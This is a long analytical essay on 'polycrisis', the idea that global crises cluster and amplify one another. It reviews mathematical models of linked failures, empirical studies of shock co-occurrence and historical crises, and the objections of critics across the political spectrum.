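| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The first worsens the second | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Each worsens the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Each worsens the other strongly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Each eases the other | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| The second worsens the first, which eases the second | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

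Two crises each start with 1 unit of harm. A link of 0.5 from one to the other adds half a unit to the total. Links of 0.5 in both directions add 2 units, because each increase in one crisis also increases the other. Each crisis rises to 1.5 (1 plus half of 1), then to 1.75 (1 plus half of 1.5), and so on towards 2.

The last row resembles the oil and financial crises of 2008. If expensive oil made the financial crisis somewhat worse, and the crash then brought the price of oil down, the two crises could have done less harm together than separately.

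Solving the equations gives the total:

x + y = [s1·(1 + b) + s2·(1 + a)] ÷ (1 − a·b)

Each trip round the loop multiplies the harm by a·b. If a·b is 0.25, each round adds a quarter as much as the one before, and the additions soon die away. At 0.81 they die away slowly, and at 1 every round adds as much as the last, so the total has no limit. Above 1 the additions grow, and the formula gives a meaningless negative number. Real crises do not cause infinite harm, because the links eventually change when people have nothing left to lose or governments step in. A value of a·b near 1 is best read as a sign that small changes in the links will have large effects.

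For example, when the link strengths a and b are both 0.5, removing the first crisis's own cause (setting s1 to zero) reduces the total from 4 to 2, while cutting one link reduces it to 2.5. When both are 0.9, removing the cause reduces the total from 20 to 10, while cutting one link reduces it to 2.9. Governments therefore need at least a rough idea of how strong the links are before deciding what to tackle first.

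In this model, a common driver could also easily be mistaken for amplification. Suppose a and b are zero, but a shared cause doubles both s1 and s2. Total harm is then 4, the same as for two crises of the original size with links of 0.5 in both directions, so an observer who knew only the total could not tell these cases apart. If a shared cause doubles the crises and the links are also 0.5, the total is 8.

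### Why linked networks can collapse suddenly

These equations are too simple to produce a sudden collapse. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) showed how such a collapse can arise when two networks depend on each other.

They considered a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each power station needs one particular computer to control it, and each computer needs one particular station for electricity. Stations are linked at random to other stations, and computers to other computers, with an average of k links each. A random share of the power stations then fails. Their computers fail too, as does any station or computer no longer connected to the main cluster of its own network. Each failure disables a partner in the other network, which may cut off more stations or computers,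 and so on until no more fail.

A single random network stays at least partly connected if more than 1/k of its members survive the initial damage, where k is the average number of links per member. For the two linked networks, the threshold is about 2.4554/k. (The paper's abstract gives 2.445, but the derivation gives 2.4554.) With an average of four links per member, a single network falls apart after losing 75 percent of its members, while the linked pair collapses after losing about 39 percent.

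Linked networks also collapse more abruptly than single ones. As damage increases, the main cluster of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing. In the linked pair with four links per node, about 31 percent of each network still works just before damage reaches the threshold, and practically none does just after.

The reason is visible in the equations. Let p be the share that survives the initial damage and P the share still working at the end. For a single random network,

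P = p·(1 − e^(−kP))

The expression in brackets is the chance that a member has at least one link to the working cluster. In the linked pair, a station needs such a link and so does its computer, so the chance enters twice:

P = p·(1 − e^(−kP))²

If P is very small, the bracket is roughly kP, so a tiny cluster in the single network can keep working as long as p·k is above 1. In the linked pair, the bracket is squared, which makes a small value much smaller. A tiny cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, and either a large part of both networks works or almost none does.

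Buldyrev and his co-authors also found that linked networks become more vulnerable when the connections within them are spread more unevenly. In a single network, hubs with very many connections protect against random damage, because most failures miss them. In linked networks, however, a hub may depend on a partner with hardly any connections, and it fails when that partner does.

In the model, collapse can be slow instead of sudden if enough members can work without a partner, as a computer can if it has an emergency power supply. A slower collapse gives people time to respond. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review of this research, reports simulations in which collapse was still abrupt when 80 percent of members needed a partner, but gradual when only 10 percent did.

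### How one tipping point moves another

Timing is the other thing a model of synchronous failure needs to explain. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014), in *Coupled catastrophes*, studied systems that each have a tipping point of their own. In their basic equation, the state x of a system changes at the rate

x − x³ + r

where r stands for a slow pressure, much like a stress. While r is low, x can stay in a low state. Once r passes about 0.385, that state disappears and x jumps to a high one.

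They then let this system influence a second one by adding a small multiple of x to the second system's equation. With a multiple of 0.1, the second system's tipping point falls from about 0.44 to about 0.27 when the first system jumps. If the pressure on the second system is between those values, the second system tips at the same moment as the first. If the pressure is lower, the second system doesn't tip yet, but it is closer to tipping than before. Stronger links widen this range, so more systems tip together.

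Until the first system jumps, the link protects the second, because the first system's low state keeps the second from tipping at 0.385, as it would on its own. Similarly, a healthy bank may help keep its neighbours solvent for years, then cause them to fail when it fails. Someone who measured the link in good times would conclude that it made the systems safer.

Brummitt and his co-authors also found that a collapse can skip a system. If one system influences a second, which influences a third, the collapse of the first may disturb the second without tipping it. That small disturbance may still tip the third if the third is close to collapse. Because the second system looks fine throughout, an investigator who looked only for a chain of collapses would miss the connection.

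They looked for such patterns in the Arab Spring, the wave of protests that began in Tunisia in December 2010. Protests might have started close together because a common cause, such as rising world food prices, tipped many countries into unrest, or because each protest encouraged the next. In the model, a common cause would tip all the systems at about the same time, even without links between them.

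The evidence was inconclusive. Among 16 countries, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with protests starting about three days earlier, which suggests that countries with higher unemployment were closer to a tipping point. National food prices did not predict when protests began. But a pressure that hit every country equally could not explain why protests began earlier in some than in others, so this result alone is weak evidence against a common cause.

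Some evidence supports contagion. Of 20 countries with protests, 11 bordered a country where protests had started earlier, which is more than would usually happen if the start dates were random. But neighbouring countries tend to have similar economies and governments, so their protests might have started at around the same time without contagion.

The researchers used data on Facebook friendships to look for signs of skipping. They found ten cases in which protests seemed to skip a country, such as when they spread from Egypt to Bahrain before reaching Saudi Arabia. That was more than in 93 percent of simulations with random dates, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The friendship data came from 2012, after most of the protests had begun, so the protests may have led to some of the friendships. Brummitt and his co-authors call their evidence circumstantial.

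### How far the models apply to societies

These models prove that, under their stated assumptions, links between systems can make collapse easier, more sudden and more closely timed. They do not establish whether the real links between finance, food and politics have these effects. Brummitt and colleagues describe their model as "two steps removed from reality" because it simplifies models that were already simplified. They also note that some complex systems may not have tipping points.

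The network model omits most of what people do in an emergency, such as repairing a power station or finding a new supplier. In the model, anything cut off from the main cluster fails at once, whereas a real hospital may have a generator and a town may have food in its warehouses. The model's links between the two networks also only spread failure, but real trade links can relieve a shortage as well as spread one.

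The model fits some systems much better than others. Power grids and computer networks depend on each other in roughly the way it assumes, and failures can spread through them before anyone has time to act. In a simulation that Havlin and colleagues reproduce, the failure of one Italian power station causes a blackout across more than half of the system. The researchers based the simulation on Italy's real power and communication networks, but they assumed that each computer server drew its power from the nearest station. The links between a war and an election are much looser, and politicians, voters and courts can change them as events unfold.

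Measurement is an even bigger obstacle. An engineer can count the links between power stations, but nobody has reliable values of a and b for inflation and political unrest, and the values probably vary between countries and years. In their 2024 guide, Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need workable ways to measure when a global system is in equilibrium and precise ways to identify the feedbacks that keep it there.

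The Cascade Institute's systems map for 2040 avoids some of this difficulty by looking for combinations of conditions that fit together. It uses cross-impact balance analysis, according to the institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* page. In this method, experts generally judge whether one condition, such as a fragmented world economy, makes another, such as a rapid shift away from fossil fuels, more or less likely. A computer then searches for sets of conditions that support one another. This could reveal a bad but stable outcome that specialists in separate fields had missed, although it would not show how likely that outcome was or which crises would lead to it.

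## Is there evidence that crises cluster and amplify one another?

Lawrence and his co-authors believe that global crises are becoming more frequent and severe, that they seem to be synchronising, and that they often make one another worse. Any of these claims could be true without the others, though people tend to treat them as one. Wars could become more common while still breaking out independently, and two crises that coincide only once a century could still make each other much worse.

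The claims also need different data. To show that crises are becoming more frequent, researchers need a count that uses the same definition and catches the same share of events in every decade. To show that crises cluster, they need dates and places, and an estimate of how often the crises would coincide by chance. Amplification is the hardest to establish. Researchers need figures on harm in places that suffered only the first of two crises, only the second, or both, and the places that suffered both must not have been weaker to begin with.

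### Are crises becoming more frequent?

In a 2025 study, Louis Delannoy and five co-authors counted sudden shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019, as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) reports. They merged six datasets covering natural disasters, failed harvests, disease outbreaks, financial crises, industrial accidents, terrorist attacks and armed conflicts. Most of these shocks are far smaller than a crisis as the Cascade Institute defines it, since a flood that kills ten people counts as a shock.

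Each kind of shock followed a different path. Climate-related shocks rose steadily from 1970 and levelled off in the early 2000s. Economic shocks peaked between 1987 and 1999, mostly because of currency crises. Conflict declined from 1995 to 2005, rose steeply until about 2010, and then fell again. Technological shocks, such as plane crashes and collapsed bridges, rose from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 300 a year in the early 2000s, then dropped to about 200.

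The twelvefold rise in recorded serious accidents between 1975 and 2003 probably overstates the real increase. There were more planes and factories, but also more people recording accidents. Delannoy and his co-authors warn that reporting became more reliable over time and that richer countries report more of their disasters. Their main source for disasters began selecting events more systematically around 2000. The count of climate-related disasters stopped rising at about the same time, as we would expect if better records had produced part of the earlier increase.

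Food production is probably a better guide, because governments publish harvest figures every year whether or not anything goes wrong. Cottrell and colleagues (2019), whose data Delannoy's team used, found that sudden losses in crops, livestock, fisheries and fish farming became notably more common over 53 years. But these findings cover only food, so they are weak evidence about banks or wars.

Delannoy's data is less useful for testing the idea of a polycrisis because it leaves out social unrest, migration, political crises and trade conflicts. It also ends in 2019, before the pandemic and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it can't show whether the 2020s have been unusual.

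Crises would be harder to count over a longer historical period because researchers define them differently. The Cascade Institute counts only sudden events as crises, whereas *From Regions to the World*, a history of global crises since the third century, allows a crisis to be short or prolonged. A researcher using the broader definition would include slow institutional breakdowns that the institute would treat as stresses, and could easily find a different trend.

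### Do crises coincide more often than chance predicts?

Delannoy and his co-authors also counted pairs of different shocks that struck the same country in the same year. If a country had a flood, a drought and a debt crisis in 1991, they recorded three pairs. They compared the total with a theoretical maximum, in which every country suffers every type of shock every year.

Co-occurrence of shocks rose worldwide from 1970 to 2000. It rose fastest in Asia, where it reached nearly 1.75 percent of the maximum, while other regions peaked at between 0.5 and 1 percent. After 2000 it fell everywhere except in the Middle East and Africa, where it stagnated. Delannoy and his co-authors acknowledge that this is hard to square with the assumption that shocks increasingly coincide. Part of the later fall may be an artefact, because the data on food production end in 2013, which would by itself remove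 some pairs of shocks from the last six years of the period studied.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre calls the clustering of shocks "not just statistically significant" but a warning signal. However, the main text of the study reports no test of statistical significance, and counting pairs of shocks that occur together can't replace one. Suppose a country records a flood in 20 percent of years and a currency crisis in 10 percent. If the two are unrelated, it will still record both in 2 percent of years. If better record-keeping then doubles both rates, it will record both in 8 percent of years, a fourfold increase even though floods and currency crises are still unrelated.

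The three most common pairs of events in the data all include terrorist attacks, which are also by far the most numerous events. Among pairs without terrorism, the most common is a flood with a currency crisis. Floods may occasionally weaken a currency, but the pair is more likely to be common because both events happen often.

A proper test would compare the number of observed pairs with the number expected by chance, as Brummitt and colleagues did for the Arab Spring by simulating random start dates. Even this test can mislead when records have improved over time. For example, if floods and currency crises each appeared in no year before 1995 and in 40 percent of years from 1995 to 2019, each would appear in 20 percent of the full 50 years. Shuffling the dates across the whole period would then produce about two coincidences. The real number would be about four, even if the two were unrelated,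 because all the recorded events fall in the same half. Researchers would have to shuffle dates within shorter periods to avoid mistaking the effect of better records for clustering.

A clear excess over chance would establish clustering but not its cause. Floods and storms often arrive together because the same weather produces both.

### The crisis of the seventeenth century

In *Global Crisis* (2013), the historian Geoffrey Parker argued that a cold period in the middle of the seventeenth century, combined with war and the decisions of rulers, brought famine, rebellion and mass death to much of the world. In his account, crises clustered because bad harvests strained many states at about the same time, and they amplified one another because governments that kept taxing and fighting made the hunger worse.

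Comparing countries is one way to check how much the cold explains. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) compares England and France, which both had failed harvests and repeated epidemics in these years. Both also had major political upheavals in the 1640s and 1650s, which fits Parker's account. But outside those decades their major civil wars did not coincide, although the cold continued. France then had a series of revolutions between 1789 and 1870, when the climate had improved, while England had none.

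Hoyer and his co-authors conclude that climate alone can never explain such events. In their view, England avoided revolution in the nineteenth century because its government remained fairly capable and part of its elite accepted reform. Two countries are too few to settle an argument about most of the world, and Parker also gave politics a large role, discussing Japan as a country that faced the same cold but largely escaped the upheaval.

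The more serious difficulty with using the seventeenth century as a test case is that historians study it as a global crisis because so much went wrong in it. To show that it was more than an unlucky century, someone would have to count the rebellions and famines in many other centuries, warm and cold, using the same criteria.

### Plausible links between ecosystems

Ecologists have looked for links between collapses more systematically than most other researchers. In *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales* (2018), Juan Rocha, Garry Peterson, Örjan Bodin and Simon Levin examined 30 kinds of regime shift. A regime shift is a large and lasting change in an ecosystem, such as a rainforest turning into savannah. The Cascade Institute later based its list of interactions between crises partly on their work.

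For each regime shift, the researchers took a diagram of causes and effects from a database that summarises more than 1,000 scientific papers. They then joined the diagrams two at a time and looked for three kinds of connection:

- **Shared drivers** are outside causes that appear in both diagrams, such as fertiliser running off farmland.
- **Domino effects** occur when part of a feedback loop in one regime shift is a driver of the other.
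- **Hidden feedbacks** are loops that exist only once the diagrams are joined. For example, one diagram might contain an arrow from fire to soil loss, and the other an arrow from soil loss to fire.

The researchers treated shared drivers as a control case because such drivers can make two ecosystems change together without either affecting the other. The approximate results for 870 pairs, counting each direction separately, are below and do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

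| Connection found | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Shared drivers only | 35% |
| Domino effects only | 4% |
| Hidden feedbacks only | 2% |
| Two kinds of connection | 28% |
| All three kinds | 10% |
| None | 19% |

45 percent of pairs had at least one domino effect or hidden feedback. This commonly quoted figure does not mean that 45 percent of ecosystem collapses lead to another. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Contagious collapses* (2018) explains that an arrow in a diagram needs only one paper with some evidence for the causal relationship. A path made of several such arrows may be real but very weak, and ecosystems that scientists have studied more will tend to have more arrows.

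A link between shifts doesn't have to be harmful. Rocha and his co-authors note that hidden feedbacks could dampen the combined changes as well as amplify them. They also found fewer hidden feedbacks than expected by chance, although pairs of shifts that had one tended to have several. They describe their links as plausible and say that more detailed studies of how each shift works are needed to determine when "plausible becomes probable".

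According to *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (2021), some researchers use "cascade" only when one abrupt change causes the next, while others use it for sequences that may not be causal. A count of reported cascades could therefore mix proven causal chains with sequences that may not be causal.

In *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts*, Rocha and Crépin (2025) asked how much the type of link matters to someone trying to prevent a collapse. Using the same 30 diagrams, they calculated the smallest share of variables that an ideal manager would have to influence to steer each system. The share was 40 percent for the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. When they combined that collapse with another regime shift, the share rose to 49 percent on average and 64 percent at most.

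Some regime shifts were easier to manage in combination. A manager would need to influence about 66 percent of the variables behind a shift in marine food webs, but only 53 percent when that shift was joined to a change in kelp forests. When two shifts share drivers, acting on those drivers helps with both, whereas a new feedback loop between them adds variables to control.

Rocha and Crépin also simulated networks of connected lakes and connected animal populations, with 9,600 runs for each. Denser connections generally increased the share of the network that recovered from pollution in the lakes, but reduced the share that recovered from overharvesting in the populations. Showing that two systems are connected therefore doesn't show that the connection does harm. Rocha and Crépin acknowledge that in most real cases nobody knows the actual structure of the network.

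### Similar shocks with different outcomes

Historical records are patchier than ecological ones, but they describe real crises. Hoyer, the historical scientist Peter Turchin and their colleagues have built a database of 168 past crises, from prehistory to the industrial age. They use it to study why some societies survive a run of disasters that would destroy others.

Their explanation centres on three pressures that build up over decades: falling living standards, too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions, and a state running out of money and legitimacy. These are stresses in the Cascade Institute's sense, and the trigger might be a drought or an assassination.

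China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) is their clearest example. In its first half, the dynasty came through several serious environmental shocks without much turmoil, partly because state granaries supplied food to people in need. By the nineteenth century, each farmer had less land, large numbers of frustrated candidates were failing the examinations for government office, and corruption had weakened the granaries. Similar shocks now coincided with a sharp rise in violence. The man who led the Taiping rebellion, perhaps the bloodiest civil war in history, had repeatedly failed those examinations. But nineteenth-century China also faced growing pressure from Britain and other foreign powers, so these internal problems may not explain all of the increase in violence.

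The Ottoman Empire provides better evidence of amplification. In the late sixteenth century it suffered severe drought, rebellions and foreign wars. Famine, violence, displacement and disease made one another worse, and parts of the empire lost at least half their people between the 1580s and the 1630s. The empire still survived, which Hoyer and colleagues attribute partly to its water systems and its ability to distribute supplies. The deaths also dampened one problem by reducing the pressure of population on land and food.

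A third case shows the risk of inferring causes from timing. Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, declined in the ninth century. Scholars have often blamed drought and war, but other settlements in the region grew as the city shrank, including some in the driest parts of the valley. Hoyer and his co-authors think that many residents left because wealth and power had become more concentrated, and that drought may have made matters worse.

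These cases are persuasive evidence that stresses matter, but the researchers chose them to show how much outcomes can vary. The researchers say they are still working to measure how strong the effects are.

Across the full database of 168 crises, however, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) found in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* that consequences such as wars and epidemics were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable. They concluded that there was no "typical" crisis. This is a problem for the view that crises generally amplify one another. If civil wars usually brought on epidemics, for instance, the two should appear together more often than they do.

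One possible reply is that the way cases get into such a database can hide a real tendency for disasters to occur together. If war and epidemics each struck in half of 100 historical periods, with no connection between them, about 25 periods would have both, 25 only war, 25 only an epidemic and 25 neither. Suppose historians remembered only the 75 periods in which something terrible happened. Every remembered period without a war would have an epidemic, but only half of those with a war would, so war would appear to protect people from disease. The selection in the actual database is less extreme, since it contains a few cases with none of the main consequences, but it probably exists to some degree.

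Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) report that the vast majority of past crises ended in mass death, institutional failure, civil war or collapse, and that societies rarely came through with only mild harm. The same problem affects this more alarming result, because a society that dealt with its troubles early might have left no crisis for historians to find. The true share of mild outcomes is therefore likely to be higher.

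### Maps of what experts expect

Because the data are so patchy, some organisations ask experts instead. The World Economic Forum has included maps of connected risks in its annual Global Risks Report since 2007. It bases the maps on surveys and shows the risks with the most connections as the most influential. In the 2023 edition, these included state collapse, the erosion of social cohesion and a cost-of-living crisis.

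Lawrence and his co-authors are fairly critical of the World Economic Forum's risk maps. They point out that a line between two risks represents a belief that the risks will appear together, and does not establish that one causes the other. The maps also leave out cases where one risk makes another less likely, and they cover a single moment, so they can't show how the links change once a crisis begins. The results also depend on who is surveyed. The Forum surveys mostly leaders and experts from the business world, and when other researchers asked scientists about the same risks, the scientists generally rated them as more likely and more harmful.

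A map of perceived links is particularly bad at distinguishing crises that amplify one another from crises that share a cause. If a war raises both food prices and unemployment, respondents will see the two rise together and may well connect them, even if neither affects the other. Respondents at Davos may also have seen more connections because "polycrisis" had become a popular word there, whether or not the world had become more connected.

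The maps are still useful for learning what decision-makers worry about and for finding possible links to test, but they aren't evidence that those links exist.

### How well the evidence supports each claim

No one has proven that crises in general are becoming more frequent. Some kinds of shock, including losses of food production, have probably become more common, but others have risen and fallen, and researchers can't yet separate the overall trend from improvements in reporting. Extending the shock data past 2019 would help, but it wouldn't fix the records from the 1970s.

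Clustering has somewhat better support, because several systems failed together in 2008 and much of Europe was in turmoil in the 1640s. But we lack evidence that such clusters occur more often than chance would produce, or that they are becoming more common. Delannoy's data could support a much stronger test than anyone seems to have published. Co-occurrence fell after 2000, so we shouldn't assume what that test would find.

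Some crises very likely amplify one another, but the evidence doesn't support this as a general rule. The export bans of 2008 worsened a food shortage, and famine, flight and disease plainly worsened one another in Ottoman Anatolia. In both cases the evidence comes from tracing a known mechanism step by step. Databases have added little so far, mainly because they record whether crises happened far better than how much harm they did. Delannoy and his co-authors left severity out altogether after finding the figures inconsistent between datasets. Until severity data improve, anyone who suspects that two crises are amplifying each other will have to trace the links in that case.

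## What do critics say against the idea?

Some crises make one another worse, but that doesn't mean anyone needs a new word for this. Many of the best-known objections date from the winter of 2022–23, when "polycrisis" became fashionable. They come from liberals who find the idea too gloomy and from Marxists who think it excuses capitalism, so an answer to one group often doesn't satisfy the other.

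### "Just history happening"

At Davos in January 2023, the historian Niall Ferguson called the polycrisis an "illusion", as Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood recount in *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*. He said that what others called a polycrisis was "just history happening".

Andreas Kluth, a Bloomberg columnist, argues the point at more length in The Business Standard's *So we're in a polycrisis. Is that even a thing?*, which appeared the same month. Kluth accepts that today's crises interlock, and traces some of the links, but doubts that this is new. Scientists already had terms such as "feedback loop" and "tipping point" for these effects, and countless causes combined to bring down the Western Roman Empire. He thinks the difference now is that people have noticed how little they understand, and "polycrisis" expresses their dread. He advises everyone to pick a crisis they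 know something about and get back to solving it.

There are plenty of precedents for a polycrisis. Drezner (2023), in *Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?*, points to the years around 1920. Troop movements and censorship had helped influenza spread, and the costs of the war and the disease weakened the postwar order. Hyperinflation and illiberal movements followed. Ville Lähde, in *The polycrisis*, suggests 1848, when potato blight, the plight of craftsmen, decades of repression and rising nationalism contributed to revolts across Europe.

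Homer-Dixon replies that conditions have changed so much in degree that the past is a poor guide. In Vox's *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, he reports that humanity uses six times as much energy as in 1950. The Earth now absorbs at least 0.9 watts per square metre more than it gives off, which adds up to the energy of 600,000 Hiroshima bombs a day. Between 1980 and 2020, air freight grew sixfold and internet use rose from almost nobody to 60 percent of humanity. World trade in goods grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, but that figure is in current prices, so part of the growth is inflation.

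He also compares humanity to a field of genetically identical corn, where a blight can spread easily from plant to plant and harms them all equally. Cholera took years to spread around the world in the nineteenth century and influenza took months in 1918, but a new disease can now do it in weeks.

These figures show that the world has changed in important ways, which Ferguson's remark doesn't address. But most of them describe the conditions for crises and offer little evidence about how crises interact. Faster travel spreads disease sooner, for example, but that doesn't mean a pandemic and a banking crisis now worsen each other more than they would have in 1920. In their op-ed, Homer-Dixon and colleagues assert that today's crises do far more harm together than they would separately, without estimating the harm in either case.

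The age of a phenomenon is a poor reason to reject a concept. If polycrises have happened before, researchers have more cases to study. Lähde says only experience can show whether "a" polycrisis is a useful research concept. Only those who use "the" polycrisis as a name for the present era need it to be unprecedented. Lähde does think it is unprecedented, because human-made objects now outweigh all living things and there is more carbon dioxide in the air than ever before in human history. He concludes that our ability to learn from history is "negligible". That goes too far, because it would rule out comparisons with 2008 or Qing China, on which much of the research depends.

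Kluth's practical advice is better than his historical argument. In the simple model of two linked crises, a specialist who solves one crisis does a lot of good. But when the links are very strong, cutting a link does far more good than solving one crisis, and people who each work only on their own crisis are unlikely to notice such a link.

### Do crises cancel out?

In November 2022 the economics blogger Noah Smith questioned the links between crises on Noahpinion. He suspected apophenia, the tendency to see connections that are weak or don't exist, and checked some arrows in a diagram by Tooze. One arrow led from China to the boycott of Russian gas, but China hadn't joined the boycott. Another led from American party politics to a bill on arms for Ukraine, but both parties supported the bill. A third led from oil prices to the climate crisis, although expensive oil gives people a reason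 to use less of it.

Smith's main argument is that what he calls buffer mechanisms counteract shocks. When supply falls, buyers cut back, which limits the price rise. Voters punish leaders who try to overturn elections, and central banks raise interest rates when they see inflation. These buffers often relieve other problems too. In 2022 China's slump held down the price of oil, which softened the effect of the war in Ukraine on Europe. The war also led the European Commission to propose raising the EU's 2030 target for renewables from 40 to 45 percent of its energy. Solar panels and batteries get cheaper as more of them are built, so Smith expected this to help the climate well beyond Europe and eventually to speed up economic growth. He called this kind of outcome a "polysolution".

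Drezner also cited the mild winter of 2022–23. A warming climate probably contributed to it, and it reduced Europe's need for energy just after Russia cut exports. The historian Harold James (2024) observed that political crises were everywhere "except in the economic data", which suggests that politics and the economy were less tightly linked than many people feared.

Some of Smith's examples are weaker than they look. He credits the Depression with the New Deal, and the Second World War with decolonisation and a better economic order. These benefits came after the crises had done enormous damage, so they don't show that crises do less harm in combination. A policy that acts as a buffer in one country can also cause a shock in another. Smith concedes that higher interest rates were sure to pull money out of some developing countries and weaken their currencies, making food and energy harder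 to buy. Political buffers can also be temporary. Smith saw the 2022 midterms as a defeat for election deniers, but two years later American voters returned Donald Trump to the presidency.

The Cascade Institute's researchers accept that one crisis can dampen another, but they think amplification is more likely. Drezner argues that they contradict themselves, because they describe global systems as too complex for anyone to predict how causes will lead to effects, yet presume to know which way the effects will usually go.

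Drezner's argument is stronger than the possible reply that a random disturbance is more likely to harm a working system than to improve it, just as hitting a running engine is unlikely to make it run better. That reply is reasonable for systems in good order, but a system in crisis is already off balance, and a second shock may push it back the other way, as China's slump did to an overheated oil market.

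To settle the dispute, researchers would have to estimate whether each crisis worsens or eases the others, and by how much, counting every route by which one affects another. In an invented example, a security crisis and a climate crisis would each do 1 unit of harm alone, and each unit of climate harm adds 0.5 to the security crisis. Each unit of security harm adds 0.3 to the climate crisis because war diverts money from climate policy, but takes away 0.5 because war speeds up the switch to renewables. An analyst who counted only the diverted money would calculate a total harm of 3.3. An analyst who counted both routes would find that each unit of security harm reduces climate harm by 0.2, for a total of 2.1, barely more than the 2 units the crises would do if they were unconnected.

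The answer can also depend on the period studied. The war raised energy prices within weeks, while a new target for 2030 takes years to have much effect.

Smith is right that diagrams with only amplifying arrows exaggerate the danger. But he hasn't shown that dampening effects usually outweigh amplifying ones, because he also chose which examples to include.

### Malthus and the buzzword

Drezner also thinks some of the reasoning behind polycrisis is "neo-Malthusianism gussied up to sound fancy". Thomas Malthus predicted around 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply, and he was wrong. Neo-Malthusians make a similar argument about other resources. Drezner points out that Homer-Dixon has argued for decades that scarcity would lead to more international violence, and that researchers who tested the claim found little support for it. He thinks much of the rest of the reasoning is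 concern about climate change, which is serious but only one problem.

The institute's researchers answer that Drezner misrepresents them by calling them neo-Malthusians, a term for people who put too much weight on population and resource depletion. Their list of global stresses includes inequality and excessive debt, so the label doesn't fit the whole framework. But Drezner is right about the emphasis. The 2015 paper on synchronous failure begins with the growth of the economy relative to nature. In Vox, Homer-Dixon uses four measures to show how new the world is: energy use, the Earth's energy imbalance, the total mass of human bodies and connectivity. Only connectivity isn't directly about population, resources or pollution.

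However, Malthus's failure is weak evidence about climate change, because rising prices reward people who find more food or oil, but markets offer little reward for keeping the climate stable. A reply to Drezner on the website Resilience accuses him of "empty name-calling" and objects that he treats the easing of supply-chain problems and energy shocks as evidence against ecological limits. The objection is fair, because a glut of computer chips in 2023 is not evidence about the climate in 2050.

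Drezner's evidence about violence does count against some of the arrows in the institute's diagrams. Some run from scarcity and extreme weather to conflict, and anyone who draws those links should address the studies that failed to find them. The evidence doesn't affect other arrows, such as those from bank failures to unemployment.

Drezner also worries that maps of interlocking disasters will make people feel helpless. He borrows the term "futility thesis" from the economist Albert Hirschman, who used it for the belief that it is too late to act. Homer-Dixon denies that his view is a counsel of despair and proposes remedies such as travel restrictions during outbreaks and more variety in software and food supplies. Drezner may still be right about how readers react, but he offers no evidence that the word "polycrisis" has this effect.

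The complaint that "polycrisis" is only a buzzword has more to do with how people use it. Gideon Rachman of the *Financial Times* asked whether it meant anything beyond a lot of bad things happening at once, some of which affect others. Lawrence partly conceded the point in *Polycrisis may be a buzzword* (The Conversation, December 2022), calling the word vague but potentially "uniquely helpful".

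Lähde offers a more general defence, arguing that no definition can stop people from using a word for their own purposes. The UN's 1987 report *Our Common Future* used "sustainability" to mean protecting the ecological systems on which human welfare depends. People later divided it into environmental, social and economic "pillars", and some now appeal to a balance among the pillars to argue against environmental policies. Nobody concludes from this that the ecological idea was empty. Lähde is right that careless use doesn't discredit a careful definition, but such a definition can still be useless.

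### Who is responsible?

Farwa Sial, a development researcher at the University of Manchester, thinks the word "polycrisis" hides the people who cause crises. In *Whose Polycrisis?* (Resilience, 2023), she complains that accounts of it make crises look "automated and self-perpetuating", and asks who the "poly-perpetrators" are. Her candidates include banks that speculated on food prices and energy companies that profited from the shortages of 2022. She also suspects that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank like the word because complexity gives them an excuse to keep offering poor countries the same loans.

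Sial adds that the world has always been in a so-called polycrisis for a ten-year-old in Afghanistan, Yemen or Haiti. Many people in rich countries began to use the word only when the disruption reached them. The institute's definition doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes stable misery and counts only harm on a global scale. A reader who takes "polycrisis" to mean "the worst problems in the world" will overlook much suffering.

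Other critics on the left blame capitalism as a whole. The economist Güney Işıkara argues in *Beating around the bush* (Developing Economics, 2022) that the jargon serves "to conceal the culprit". Palley (2026), in *Capitalism and the Polycrisis*, contrasts two explanations: either the crises are "bad apples" with separate causes, which leaves the free-market ideal intact, or the barrel is bad and capitalism is producing them all. In a March 2026 post on the blog Progress in Political Economy, Andreas Bieler objects that polycrisis accounts treat the present as exceptional when capitalism has always had crises. Ferguson makes a similar complaint, although the two would draw opposite conclusions from it.

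Cant (2025), in *The mirage of polycrisis*, makes a subtler criticism of Tooze, who wrote that a problem becomes a crisis "when it challenges our ability to cope". Cant asks who "we" are, and concludes that Tooze is thinking from the standpoint of the state. Cant pictures the state as a spider trying to hold a web of crises steady. Readers who adopt this view start looking for ways to stabilise a system that, in Cant's opinion, exploits them. This describes Tooze's essay fairly, but it doesn't apply to every use of the idea, because someone who wanted to overthrow the system would also need to know how its crises spread.

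Lähde replies that environmental problems, at least, have no single root. He accepts that global capitalism drove climate change. But lead poisoned people before capitalism existed, and species disappear because of poverty as well as wealth. The severe crises that amplified one another in Ottoman Anatolia around 1600 also came before industrial capitalism. Societies can therefore suffer entangled crises without capitalism, though it may still have caused today's.

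Albert (2025), in *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis*, gives the best answer to this dispute and sympathises with both sides. He agrees with the Marxists that the institute treats climate change, the energy transition and AI as separate stresses when capitalism has shaped all three. The challenges of AI, for example, arise partly because powerful, profit-seeking firms control the technology. But he doesn't think capitalism explains everything. States also fight because no authority stands above them, and racism and patriarchy are older than capitalism. He also faults Marxists for concentrating on how capitalism causes each crisis and neglecting how the crises then worsen one another.

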